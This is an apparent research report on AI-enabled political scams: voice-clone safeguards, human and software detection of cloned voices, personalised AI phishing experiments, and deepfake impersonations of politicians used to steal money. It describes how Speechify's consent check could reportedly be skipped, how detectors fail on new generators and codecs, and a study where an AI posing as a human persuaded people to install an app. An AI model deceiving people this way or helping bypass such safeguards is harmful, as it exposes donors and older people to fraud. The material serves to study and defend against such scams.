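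Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole market. The researchers tested whether they could make a clone, not whether it would fool anyone.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* called for technical checks of consent. Brookman's testimony also recommends that companies block unauthorised clones of politicians, refuse text that contains phrases common in scams, and collect credit card details so that investigators can trace a fraudulent recording to a customer. Blocking clones of politicians would help most against the impersonation of candidates, and it should be easier than protecting everyone, since a company could compare each upload with a list of candidates' voices. A list that covered only famous politicians would miss most of the people running for Congress.

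More than 75,000 people have since signed a petition urging the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, to hold cloning companies accountable, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*.

In July 2026 a consumer group and law students from UCLA retested Speechify, one of the six companies, and complained about it to the FTC and state attorneys general. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a safeguard that Brookman had not mentioned, a prompt to read a particular script aloud. But the complaint alleges that Speechify doesn't check whether the recording matches the script, and that users can skip the prompt by uploading a file, after which they only have to tick a box.

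The testers cloned Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had it repeat the message from the 2024 robocall. They also got the service to read several known scam scripts, including a call from a grandchild who needs bail money. Cloning a voice with Speechify requires a recording of 5 to 60 seconds and a plan advertised at $19 a month, although the complaint says customers have to pay for a whole year.

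These are one side's allegations, made in a request for regulators to investigate (Consumer Federation of America, 2026), and not findings by the regulators. If they are accurate, Speechify's protection against cloning a politician was hardly better in 2026 than in 2025. There seems to be no comparable public retest of the other five companies, so some may have improved.

### Do listeners hear the same person?

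A cloned voice has to sound like the candidate and like a human being. Researchers usually test these separately, and listeners are not equally accurate on both.

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, using only two of each person's 32 recordings. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices might be artificial.

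When a real recording was paired with a clone of the same person's voice, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for two different people with similar voices. Listeners could therefore usually tell similar voices apart, but most clones convinced them.

Tang and Groh found lower figures in a larger experiment with 1,290 listeners. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of its owner to be the same person in 59% of responses and different people in 41%. They weren't asked about AI, and they also judged two genuine recordings of the same speaker to be different people in 31% of responses, so the 41% isn't a rate of detecting clones. On that comparison, using a clone lowered the match rate by only about 10 percentage points.

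The two experiments' results are more similar than they appear. In both, listeners accepted a clone roughly five-sixths as often as they accepted a second real recording. Tang and Groh's task was probably harder because their real clips came from different interviews, where a speaker's mood and microphone can change, while Barrington's speakers all used the same web application. The experiments also used different cloning services.

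### Can listeners tell that a voice is artificial?

In the other experiment by Barrington and colleagues, 300 people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues gave younger listeners a similar task in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026). Bhatti and colleagues used the opening lines of scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes. Half the clips in each experiment were real, so guessing would score 50%.

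| Experiment | Listeners | What they heard | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Real voices and clones, about 5 seconds on average | 67% for real voices, 61% for clones |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172, aged 18 to 30 | 20 real voices and 20 clones, under 3 seconds on average | 54% overall |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | 8 human and 8 AI recordings of scam scripts, 10 to 15 seconds each | 37.5% overall |

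Many earlier studies put people's accuracy between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Clones may have improved and become harder to detect, but the table is weak evidence for that. Barrington and Ivory both used clones from the same ElevenLabs tool, but Ivory's clips were shorter, the speakers were reading aloud, and listeners could play each clip only once. Barrington's listeners did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech, so Ivory's lower score may be due more to the clips' length and the scripted speech than to better clones.

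The 37.5% score in Bhatti's experiment is the most striking number and also the least reliable. A score below 50% would normally mean that listeners could hear a difference but drew the wrong conclusion. With only 22 listeners, two human speakers and two AI voices, however, one stiff human reader could produce the same result. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The AI voices were stock voices rather than clones, so the experiment is more relevant to a caller who claims to work for a campaign than to one who imitates the candidate.

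Ivory's listeners were about as confident when they were wrong about a voice as when they were right, averaging 3.74 and 3.83 on a scale of 1 to 5. They did better on faces, where they were right 65% of the time and their confidence was a somewhat better guide to their accuracy.

Listeners also tend to judge voice clones to be human. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports a consistent bias in this direction, although people did not call AI voices human more often than real ones overall. Knowing the speaker's voice may not prevent this. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites an experiment in which participants who knew a professor's voice correctly recognised a clone of it in only 37% of cases.

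Older people are a common target of fraud, but Ivory's experiment excluded everyone over 30. Sun and colleagues cite a large study in which older people were easier to fool. Barrington and colleagues, whose listeners were between 18 and 77, found no effect of age on how well people told real voices from clones.

### Which clues help?

The experiments give little support for any fixed list of clues to AI voices, such as the odd breathing, flat emotion or missing "ums" that people are often told to listen for. Breathing was the only clue associated with better answers among Ivory's listeners, but the worst performers in Barrington's experiment were especially reliant on it. Bhatti's listeners gave great weight to pauses and filler words, which the researchers had written into the AI's scripts.

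Background noise is another poor clue. Barrington's listeners often mentioned it, but it didn't help them, and real phone calls have all sorts of it.

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping the caller talking by asking open-ended questions. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for clips of people reading aloud, 77% for spontaneous answers and 83% for clips that combined the two. However, the researchers made the clones from transcripts of real people's speech, and nobody questioned a live clone. A longer conversation also gives a scammer more time to persuade.

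Training people to detect synthetic speech has had mixed results. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites a study in which training sessions helped. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate.

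### What a phone line hides

A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Much of the hiss in sounds like "s" and "f" lies above that range, as does some of the fine detail that older speech generators reproduced poorly. The line therefore removes some of the evidence that might expose a fake, and a listener can blame a bad connection if the voice still sounds metallic or broken. Many newer calls carry a wider range of frequencies, so the amount lost varies from call to call.

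None of the experiments in the table played its clips over a phone line, so it is hard to say how much phone audio affects listeners' judgments. The participants also knew they were judging voices. Barrington and colleagues point out that people pay less attention to a voice in everyday life and are probably easier to fool. A donor who gets a call during dinner is thinking about the candidate and the money, and may never wonder whether the voice is real.

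### How detectors do outside the laboratory

Software can pick up traces in a recording that people can't hear. Researchers often rate a detector by its equal error rate. They adjust its threshold for labeling a recording fake until the percentage of fakes it misses equals the percentage of real recordings it wrongly flags, and that percentage is the score. A perfect detector would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%.

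Some of the best detection results come from *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (Cui and Zhu, 2026), which reports an average equal error rate of 1.51% on several standard collections of recordings, and between 3.91% and 5.65% on languages absent from the detector's training data.

Other recent work is less encouraging. *ICLAD* (2026) reports that detectors make almost no mistakes on fakes recorded in studio conditions, but do much worse on real-world fakes, which have background noise, echoes and compression. One reason is that a detector can learn the features of particular generators instead of what fakes have in common. According to *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (2026), it then often fails when scammers switch to a generator that wasn't in its training data.

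Researchers tested leading audio detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection they built from fakes that circulated online in 2024. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that the detectors' AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, fell by about half compared with earlier tests. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real recording. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guesswork, so a detector that had been nearly perfect would end up close to guessing. The collection doesn't include fakes made with the newest generators.

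Commercial detectors can also rate a cloned voice as almost certainly real. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* describes a test of a detector called HIVE on 20 clones from ElevenLabs, Speechify and PlayHT. HIVE gave 16 of them a likelihood of at least 0.83 of being fake, and correctly passed all four genuine recordings. It gave the other four clones 0.19 or less, including one at 0.00. Three of these four came from ElevenLabs. The researchers made some of the clones from WhatsApp recordings and some from microphone recordings, but 20 clones are too few to tell whether that mattered.

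Phone and internet services compress speech before sending it, which can also make fakes harder to identify. Ordinary methods such as MP3 weaken detectors moderately, while neural codecs, which use AI to compress speech and rebuild it at the other end, weaken them severely, according to experiments on seven neural codecs in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026). Some voice generators build speech from the same kind of compressed code, so a real person's call may contain traces that a detector treats as signs of a fake. The detectors that relied on these traces were the most fragile.

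Developers can repair some of this. In *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026), further training restored a detector's performance on MP3 files, noisy recordings and audio limited to the telephone frequency range. But the developers knew what kind of damage to expect, whereas on a real call they would not know which codec, phone and voice generator the caller had used.

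A donor would also need to know whether the voice is cloned before she pays, but most detectors analyse a complete recording, not a call in progress. Many require users to upload the audio to a company's computers. Screening every call this way would give software access to private conversations, which Barrington and colleagues consider a serious privacy problem.

### Why most alarms could be false

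Even a detector that worked as advertised on phone calls would produce many false alarms, because most calls are real. Suppose a phone company screens 20,000 calls that claim to come from campaigns, and 1 in 200 uses a cloned voice. There are then 100 fake calls and 19,900 real ones. Suppose also that the detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real calls:

| | Calls | Flagged | Not flagged |
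|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Real | 19,900 | 995 | 18,905 |
| Total | 20,000 | 1,090 | 18,910 |

Only 95 of the 1,090 alarms, about 9%, are correct. When the detector flags someone calling as a campaign volunteer, the caller is about ten times as likely to be genuine as fake.

The figure of 1 in 200 is invented, and nobody seems to know the real one. If fakes are rarer, an even smaller share of the alarms would be right. The detector's equal error rate of 5% is similar to Cui and Zhu's on unfamiliar languages. At their best rate, 1.51%, the company would catch 98 or 99 fakes and flag about 300 real calls, so roughly a quarter of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right while still catching 95 fakes, it could flag no more than 95 of the 19,900 real calls, or less than 0.5%.

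People would do far worse. A listener as accurate as those in Barrington's experiment would flag 61 of the fakes and mistakenly flag about 6,500 of the real calls.

The same detector is much more useful when a recording is already suspect. If 1 in 5 of the recordings voters complained about were fake, about 83% of the detector's alarms on them would be right. It makes more sense for an investigator to run suspicious recordings through a detector than for a phone company to interrupt every call with a warning.

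Only 5 in 18,910 of the calls that the detector doesn't flag would be fake, or about 1 in 3,800. This assumes that the detector catches 95% of fakes, which is doubtful if scammers use a generator that it wasn't trained on.

A detector checks only whether a voice is artificial, so a donor can't rely on it to identify a scam. It would be right to flag an authorised clone that a campaign might use of its own candidate, even though the call is legitimate. A human con artist who claims to work for the campaign would not set it off.

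### What a watermark can prove

An audio watermark is a pattern that a voice generator adds to its output. People can't hear it, but software built to look for it can find it. Because this software checks for a known pattern, while a detector has to infer from small flaws that a voice is fake, its designers can make false alarms very rare. That would solve much of the problem in the example above.

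A watermark detector can only find marked speech. Barrington and colleagues expect watermarks to help but warn that scammers will use any generator that doesn't add them. Scammers can also run a generator on their own computers and leave the watermark out. The watermark has to survive compression and the narrow frequency range of a phone line, and the receiving phone or network needs software to look for it.

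If the software finds a watermark, a donor can be almost certain that the voice came from a generator, though the candidate may have given permission. If it finds none, the caller could be a person or an unmarked clone.

Watermarks may be more useful after a fraud than during the call. Brookman recommended that companies mark their audio and offer a tool to recognise recordings made with their products. An investigator with a saved voicemail could then find out which company's software produced it, and the company's payment records might lead to the customer, unless the customer had paid with a stolen card.

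## Do AI-written messages deceive more people?

A fake campaign text succeeds if the reader clicks, pays or hands over her details. Knowing that AI wrote it would hardly help her spot the scam, since genuine campaigns use AI too. The FBI says that realistic AI-made messages make scams harder to detect, but it cites no evidence. Experiments suggest that smoother wording alone does little to make scams more effective. Personal details do more, and AI can add them for very little money.

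### What language models change

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lets scammers write fluently in languages they barely speak. Researchers from two American universities and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of spam emails in April 2025 (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The senders mainly used it to fix typos and grammar, and kept old tactics such as urgency. They also produced several versions of a message to see which worked best. Varying the text probably also helps messages get past filters that look for known wording.

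A model connected to a search engine can also look someone up and mention what it finds in the message. Phishing tailored to a particular person is called spear phishing, and it used to require a human to research each target. If the target replies, a chatbot can carry on the conversation.

### AI against human experts

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly through universities. The participants expected marketing emails, not phishing. Each person got one of four kinds of email, and the researchers counted who clicked on the link:

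| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so one extra click would raise its click rate by four percentage points. The true rate for the fully automated emails could plausibly be from 35% to 70%.

The AI's emails scored 54% and the spam 12%, but the human experts' email also scored 54%, so the gap can't be credited to AI alone. The experts' email offered research jobs to students, and the AI's emails mentioned the recipient's own work. Both suited their readers much better than the spam did. About 40% of the people who explained their reaction to an AI email said the personal content had made them trust it, against about 20% for the experts' email. People who were suspicious most often cited the sender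 rather than the writing.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal article that reports the same click rates from the same experiment, so it doesn't show how newer models perform.

A much larger experiment, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), tested phishing that seemed to come from inside the recipient's organisation. It involved about 9,000 staff over 11 months. The AI-written emails worked as well as human-written ones, and nearly 10% of recipients gave away their login details, according to the summary in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026).

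### Older volunteers

Reuters (2025) worked with the 101-person study's lead author to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older Americans. Reporters had five chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. About 11% of the volunteers clicked a link, and four of the nine emails drew no clicks.

For comparison, Reuters cited the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' test emails deceived employees 5.8% of the time. But the volunteers each received several emails, so their rate per email may have been well below 11%. They also knew they were in a study about email, and they received no human-written scams to compare against. The test confirms that AI-written phishing can deceive older people, but not that it deceives more of them than human-written phishing does.

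### The 2026 test at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the best comparison so far of AI-written and human-written phishing emails, tested on 7,741 employees of a German university. For some staff, software searched the web for the person's email address, wrote a profile from the first five results and composed an email to match. A researcher with expertise in phishing wrote another 100 personalised emails, spending five minutes researching and two minutes writing each one. Other staff got a general message written by either AI or a human.

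| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| General, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| General, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives the first rate as 10.0%, which is the share of emails sent rather than delivered.)

The two general messages come closest to testing wording alone, and the AI-written one did no better than the human-written one. The AI's message was an invitation to a survey and the human's was about a password, so they differed in more than wording. But the human-written message resembled ones from the university's earlier phishing training, which should have given the AI-written one an advantage.

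In a study by Czybik and colleagues, people the software could find online clicked on AI-personalised emails at about 1.8 times the rate of general ones, which is a substantial effect. The researchers sent general emails to 600 such people, who clicked on 32 of the 547 that arrived, or 5.9%. They conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but that overstates the effect because the software could personalise emails only for people it found online, while most of the general emails went to people it couldn't find, who clicked less.

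More information about a person didn't always make the email more effective. Only 6.3% of the people with the longest profiles clicked, compared with over 12% of the rest. The software tended to paraphrase long profiles, so their emails contained fewer concrete details.

Some features of the experiment probably kept click rates down. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the software used small models that could run on a single graphics card. In a brief trial, ChatGPT wrote better profiles, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. But the university also let the emails bypass its spam filter. This may not have mattered much, since the filter caught only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them.

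The participants were university staff, and the emails were about university life. A scammer targeting political donors could use the FEC's public records of people who gave more than $200, but nobody seems to have measured how well that would work.

### What readers find suspicious

Surveys also suggest that personal details make phishing emails seem less suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people found AI-written emails based on social media posts less suspicious than real phishing emails. Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten AI emails they found most suspicious, but in only two of the ten they found least suspicious.

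In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants sorting emails mistook 25.3% of synthetic phishing emails for legitimate ones and wrongly flagged 11.2% of legitimate emails. The experiment included no human-written phishing for comparison, so it can't show whether AI makes phishing harder to spot.

### From a click to a loss

Clicking a link doesn't harm the victim by itself, unless the link installs malicious software. Before she loses money, she usually has to enter information on the page that opens, and the payment has to go through. One of the Reuters volunteers, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had once given his card details to a real scammer who claimed he owed delivery fees. He lost no money because his bank blocked the $200 charge.

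Some research relies on hypothetical clicks instead of real ones. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), for example, asked people in a survey whether they would open the link in a message.

Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for how many clicks on phishing links lead to a payment, so they used one from legitimate marketing, where a typical site turns 2.35% of clicks into sales. The rate varies by industry from 0.6% to 7.9%. If 100,000 people get a scam email and 10% click, between 60 and 790 would pay at those rates. That thirteenfold range is much wider than any difference AI made to the click rate in the German experiment.

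### Why cheaper messages matter

A scam breaks even when the money taken from victims covers the cost of sending the messages. If a message costs 10 cents and each victim loses $50, the scammer needs one victim per 500 messages to break even. If the cost falls to 1 cent, the scammer needs only one per 5,000. Scams that used to lose money can therefore become profitable, even if the messages are no more convincing.

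This works only if the whole cost falls, including delivery. A scammer who sends everyone the same text writes it only once, so almost all his costs are for delivery. If delivery accounts for 9 of the 10 cents, eliminating the cost of writing lowers the total only to 9 cents.

The savings are much greater for personalised messages. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research a person and write an email by hand, which costs about $3.10 at the average Russian wage, the rate they used for a scammer abroad. Their software did the same work for about 4 cents, plus a cent to send the email. If each victim loses $136, as they assumed, a scammer breaks even with one victim for every 44 emails written by hand, or one for every 2,720 written by the software. They also estimated that building the software would take about $16,000 of an engineer's time, and that at the 2.35% rate a scammer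 would need more than 10,000 targets to recover that cost.

At the German university, the researcher's emails had more than twice the click rate of the software's. But the software prepared its emails in about 50 hours, and in that time the researcher could have written only about 430. At the researcher's click rate, those would have drawn about 105 clicks, compared with the software's 330. AI can therefore deceive more people even when its messages are less effective than a skilled human's.

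### When the target writes back

Someone selling a campaign investment pool may have to answer questions and win the buyer's trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI can do this. For a week, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with a human and an AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

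The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle game, which could explain part of the gap. Still, this is the only one of these experiments in which AI clearly beat humans, and it did so through a week of attentive conversation rather than one well-written message.

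### Images and copied websites

Scammers can also use AI to make pictures. AARP, an organisation for Americans over 50, cites a 2025 UK study in which people identified AI-made images and voice clones only 51% of the time. Scammers can copy real photographs of a candidate, so AI is more useful for showing scenes that never happened, such as the candidate endorsing an investment. In July 2026 IC3 described scammers who posed as FBI staff, used AI-made videos to promote their fraud, and copied websites to collect victims' personal information.

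Copying a website was already cheap. A man who had been forced to work in a scam compound in Cambodia told Gressel and colleagues that a replica investment site cost a little over $200, including the source code.

### Did scammers need better prose?

There is a good case that AI-written messages don't deceive more people. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment from 2017, years before ChatGPT, in which 7,225 students received fake emails of eight kinds. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% did when the email threatened their course registration. The topic therefore made a bigger difference than AI personalisation did at the German university. A text telling someone that she isn't registered to vote makes a similar threat. The review also covers a study of about 62,000 British public employees, who clicked more when an email appealed to authority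 or urgency, especially authority. A scammer can appeal to authority without AI by posing as an election office.

Scammers also need phone numbers, web addresses and a way to collect the money. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of mobile scam messages posted on Reddit, points to ready-made phishing kits that let unskilled scammers set up messages and fake pages cheaply. It also mentions a company in the Philippines that supplied web addresses to hundreds of thousands of scam sites. The researchers couldn't tell which messages AI had written, so they couldn't measure AI's influence.

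People who have worked in Southeast Asian scam compounds describe similar limits. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of these insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish and draft replies. But insiders also said that forced labour was cheaper than paying for AI to run the conversations, and that senior staff took over to extract the money. AI prices have fallen since then, so forced labour may no longer be cheaper.

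These limits matter most for mass texts, which never took much work to write. They matter less for personalised scams, which were rare because they took hours of human work. The difficulty of collecting payments also doesn't protect people from a fake voter registration page, since there is no payment for a bank to block.

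## Have AI imitations of politicians been used to steal money?

Criminals have used AI imitations of politicians to steal money, mostly by promoting fake investments. But there seems to be no public, confirmed case of a scammer using a candidate's cloned voice to collect campaign donations. The best-known imitation, a 2024 robocall in Joe Biden's voice, took no money.

### Imitations meant to change votes

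On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents got a recorded call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice said their vote "makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". WBUR (2024) reported that the call falsely suggested that people who voted in the primary couldn't vote in the general election.

The evidence for AI is strong in this case. The day after the calls, the state's attorney general said only that the voice appeared to be artificial (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit*, 2024). Investigators then traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had paid a magician to make the recording. Kramer admitted the scheme, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. His client, Dean Phillips, was running against Biden in the primary but didn't know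 about the calls. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed a $6 million penalty for breaking the law on caller ID, not for theft.

Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat who got the robocall, told Fortune (2024) that she recognised Biden's voice at once and didn't think to question it. She realised the call was a scam because the message made no sense. A request for a donation would have made sense, so the cloned voice might have been more dangerous in a fundraising call. But nobody tried that, so the robocall doesn't show how many people would have paid.

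In the 2026 campaign, candidates also faced AI imitations made by their opponents. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an ad from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, seems to deliver a speech to the camera that he never filmed. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads containing AI-made material, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reported that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns.

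An attack ad may mislead voters, but it doesn't trick them into paying a criminal. Political groups spent the $137 million on persuasion, so it isn't a measure of fraud.

### Imitations of senior officials

In May 2025 the FBI warned that attackers had been impersonating senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The attackers wanted access to personal accounts, and the FBI mentioned stealing money only as something they might try later with the contact details they had collected.

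An updated alert in December, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traced the activity back to 2023 and added wire transfers to the list of requests. The approach usually went like this:

1. The target got a text that seemed to come from, say, a member of Congress or the cabinet, about a subject the target knew well.
2. Almost immediately, the sender asked to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal or WhatsApp.
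3. There the sender built trust, for example by discussing trade policy, offering a meeting with the president or suggesting that a company was considering the target for its board.
4. The sender then asked for something. It might be a login code that exposed the target's contact list, a copy of a passport, an introduction to someone else or a transfer to a foreign bank.

An attacker can use the contact list to decide whom to approach next and whose name to use. The FBI gave no total for the money requested and didn't say that anyone had paid. Biometric Update's *AI impersonation attacks against US officials growing more sophisticated, FBI warns* reported that victims gave up money "in some cases", but the alert supports only the claim that attackers asked for it.

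In May 2025, someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff, contacted senators, governors and business leaders. The impersonator asked for a cash transfer in one case, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Krebs on Security (2025). Some lawmakers became suspicious when "Wiles" asked questions about Trump that the real Wiles could have answered. The White House confirmed an investigation. SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles* says the voice "may have been" AI-generated.

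In the other incident, an impostor using Secretary of State Marco Rubio's name and voice contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The aim was to gain access to "information or accounts", according to a State Department cable reported in Axios' *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams* (2025). The authorities didn't know who was responsible, so it could have been a foreign intelligence service with no interest in money.

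A scammer could try the same steps on a wealthy campaign donor, but the FBI didn't mention donations in either alert.

### The call from Italy's defence minister

The clearest case of theft by phone was in Italy in early 2025. People claiming to work for the defence ministry called prominent business figures, including the fashion designer Giorgio Armani, from what looked like government numbers in Rome. They then handed the phone to a man they said was the minister, Guido Crosetto. He asked for money to free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East and said the government couldn't be seen to pay.

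Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million in two transfers, believing the Bank of Italy would repay him. Police later traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it, according to Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025). ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reported that two Dutch nationals were under investigation and that the callers had allegedly asked Moratti for another million.

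The theft is well established, since Moratti filed a complaint and police found the money. The evidence that the caller used AI is weaker, because Reuters attributed that claim to Crosetto, who wasn't on the calls. The caller could have used voice conversion software, but a good mimic might also have fooled listeners, especially those who didn't know the minister well.

The scammers also relied on more than the voice. They used a phone number that looked right, had someone pose as an official to make the introduction, gave Moratti a reason to keep quiet, and promised that he would get his money back. Even so, he is the only target believed to have paid.

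### Politicians who seem to recommend investments

Most of the reported losses come from online ads in which a politician appears to endorse an investment. In the summer of 2025 Judy Skene, an 86-year-old from Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, saw a Facebook video of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, promoting a cryptocurrency platform. She assumed it was trustworthy, according to Toronto Life's *An Ontario senior lost $900,000 in a crypto scam*. After the video drew her in, the scammers persuaded her to make bigger payments by cashing in her retirement funds, mortgaging her flat and taking an advance on her credit card, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1532* (2026).

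Deborah Friesen, also from Ontario, was watching craft videos when a similar ad appeared. "It looked exactly like Mark Carney, it was Mark Carney," she says in CP24's *‘I couldn’t stop crying’* (2026).

In India, scammers used an AI-generated video of Trump to advertise an app called Trump Hotel Rental. The Week's *Karnataka Lawyer duped by cyber fraudsters using AI-generated Trump video* (2025) describes a lawyer who paid 1,500 rupees (less than $20) to activate an account that promised 3% a day. The app paid him at first, as a Ponzi scheme does, so he put in more. The app ran for about six months, and more than 200 people complained to the police, according to Asian Hospitality.

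In the Philippines, a doctored clip of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. helped scammers take 93 million pesos from a doctor who thought she was investing it, according to GMA News' *Doctor loses P93M in Marcos deepfake video scam; 2 suspects nabbed*. Police arrested two suspects she had invested with after they accepted marked money from her. Which?'s *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* describes a former police officer in Belfast who saw a Facebook ad in which the Labour politician Keir Starmer appeared to discuss investment bonds. Later that day, a video of the money-saving expert Martin Lewis seemed to recommend the same bonds. In California, buyers of "Golden Eagles" expected to trade them in at Bank of America for a profit, according to ABC7 News' *Bay Area victim duped by AI-generated Trump gold investment scam* (2025).

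| Politician shown | Who lost money | Reported loss | How the source describes the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carney | Skene | Over C$900,000 | "Alleged" AI deepfake |
| Carney | Friesen | C$13,000 of the C$83,000 she lost in all | Deepfake |
| Trump | More than 200 people in Karnataka, India | Almost 20 million rupees (about $231,700) | AI-generated |
| Marcos | A doctor | 93 million pesos (over $1.5 million) | Manipulated; "deepfake" in the headline |
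| Starmer | A former police officer | £2,350 | Deepfake |
| Trump | Buyers of "Golden Eagles" | Thousands of dollars | "Appears to be" AI |

Several of these figures come from the victims themselves. The endorsements were certainly false, since Carney was not selling cryptocurrency on Facebook. But AI may not have made every video, because an editor can also put a new soundtrack over real footage.

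Scammers can use a politician's picture instead of a video. In January 2026 the Vancouver Police Department's *VPD warns public of cryptocurrency scams* (2026) described an 82-year-old man who had answered an ad showing a picture of Carney. The same warning mentions no politician in its account of a 55-year-old woman who lost C$565,000 to a man she believed was an investor. He persuaded her to pay into an "investment pool" over several months, mainly through WhatsApp and WeChat.

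The California case may be linked to campaign money, because "Patriot Eagle" is also the name of a product in the Trump Bucks case. The sellers in that trade allegedly claimed to be funding Trump's re-election, and they used a deepfake of him in their ads. This is probably the closest case on record to someone using a deepfake of a candidate to raise fake campaign funds. But nobody seems to have shown that any particular buyer both saw a deepfake and thought the money was going to a campaign.

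### Deepfakes that offer government money

The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, looked at the biggest buyers of political ads on Facebook and Instagram in mid-2025 and identified 63 of them as scammers in *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*. Some of them used deepfakes of Trump or of prominent politicians on the left, including Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, to advertise relief payments that didn't exist.

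The group's evidence of manipulation is better than in most of the investment cases. In one ad, Trump stood in the White House Rose Garden and seemed to promise "$5,000 per American". The researchers matched the footage to a speech he gave on 2 April 2025 and found no such promise in the transcript. The advertiser aimed the ad at people over 65 and reached an estimated audience of more than a million for no more than $3,000, or about a third of a cent per person.

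The 63 advertisers spent $49 million on about 150,600 ads. That figure measures ad spending, not victims' losses, and many of the ads contained no deepfake. Some sold "free" hats and tumblers that came with a monthly charge. The group made its own judgments about who was a scammer, based on signs such as false benefits, complaints to the Better Business Bureau and ads that Meta had removed. Still, advertisers rarely spend that much for long unless the ads bring in money.

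In these deepfakes, the politicians offer money instead of asking for it. This may work better for scammers than a fake fundraising appeal because it can attract people who would never donate to a campaign. Some of the ads led to forms that collected names and email addresses, so victims could lose personal data before paying anything.

### Has a cloned candidate collected donations?

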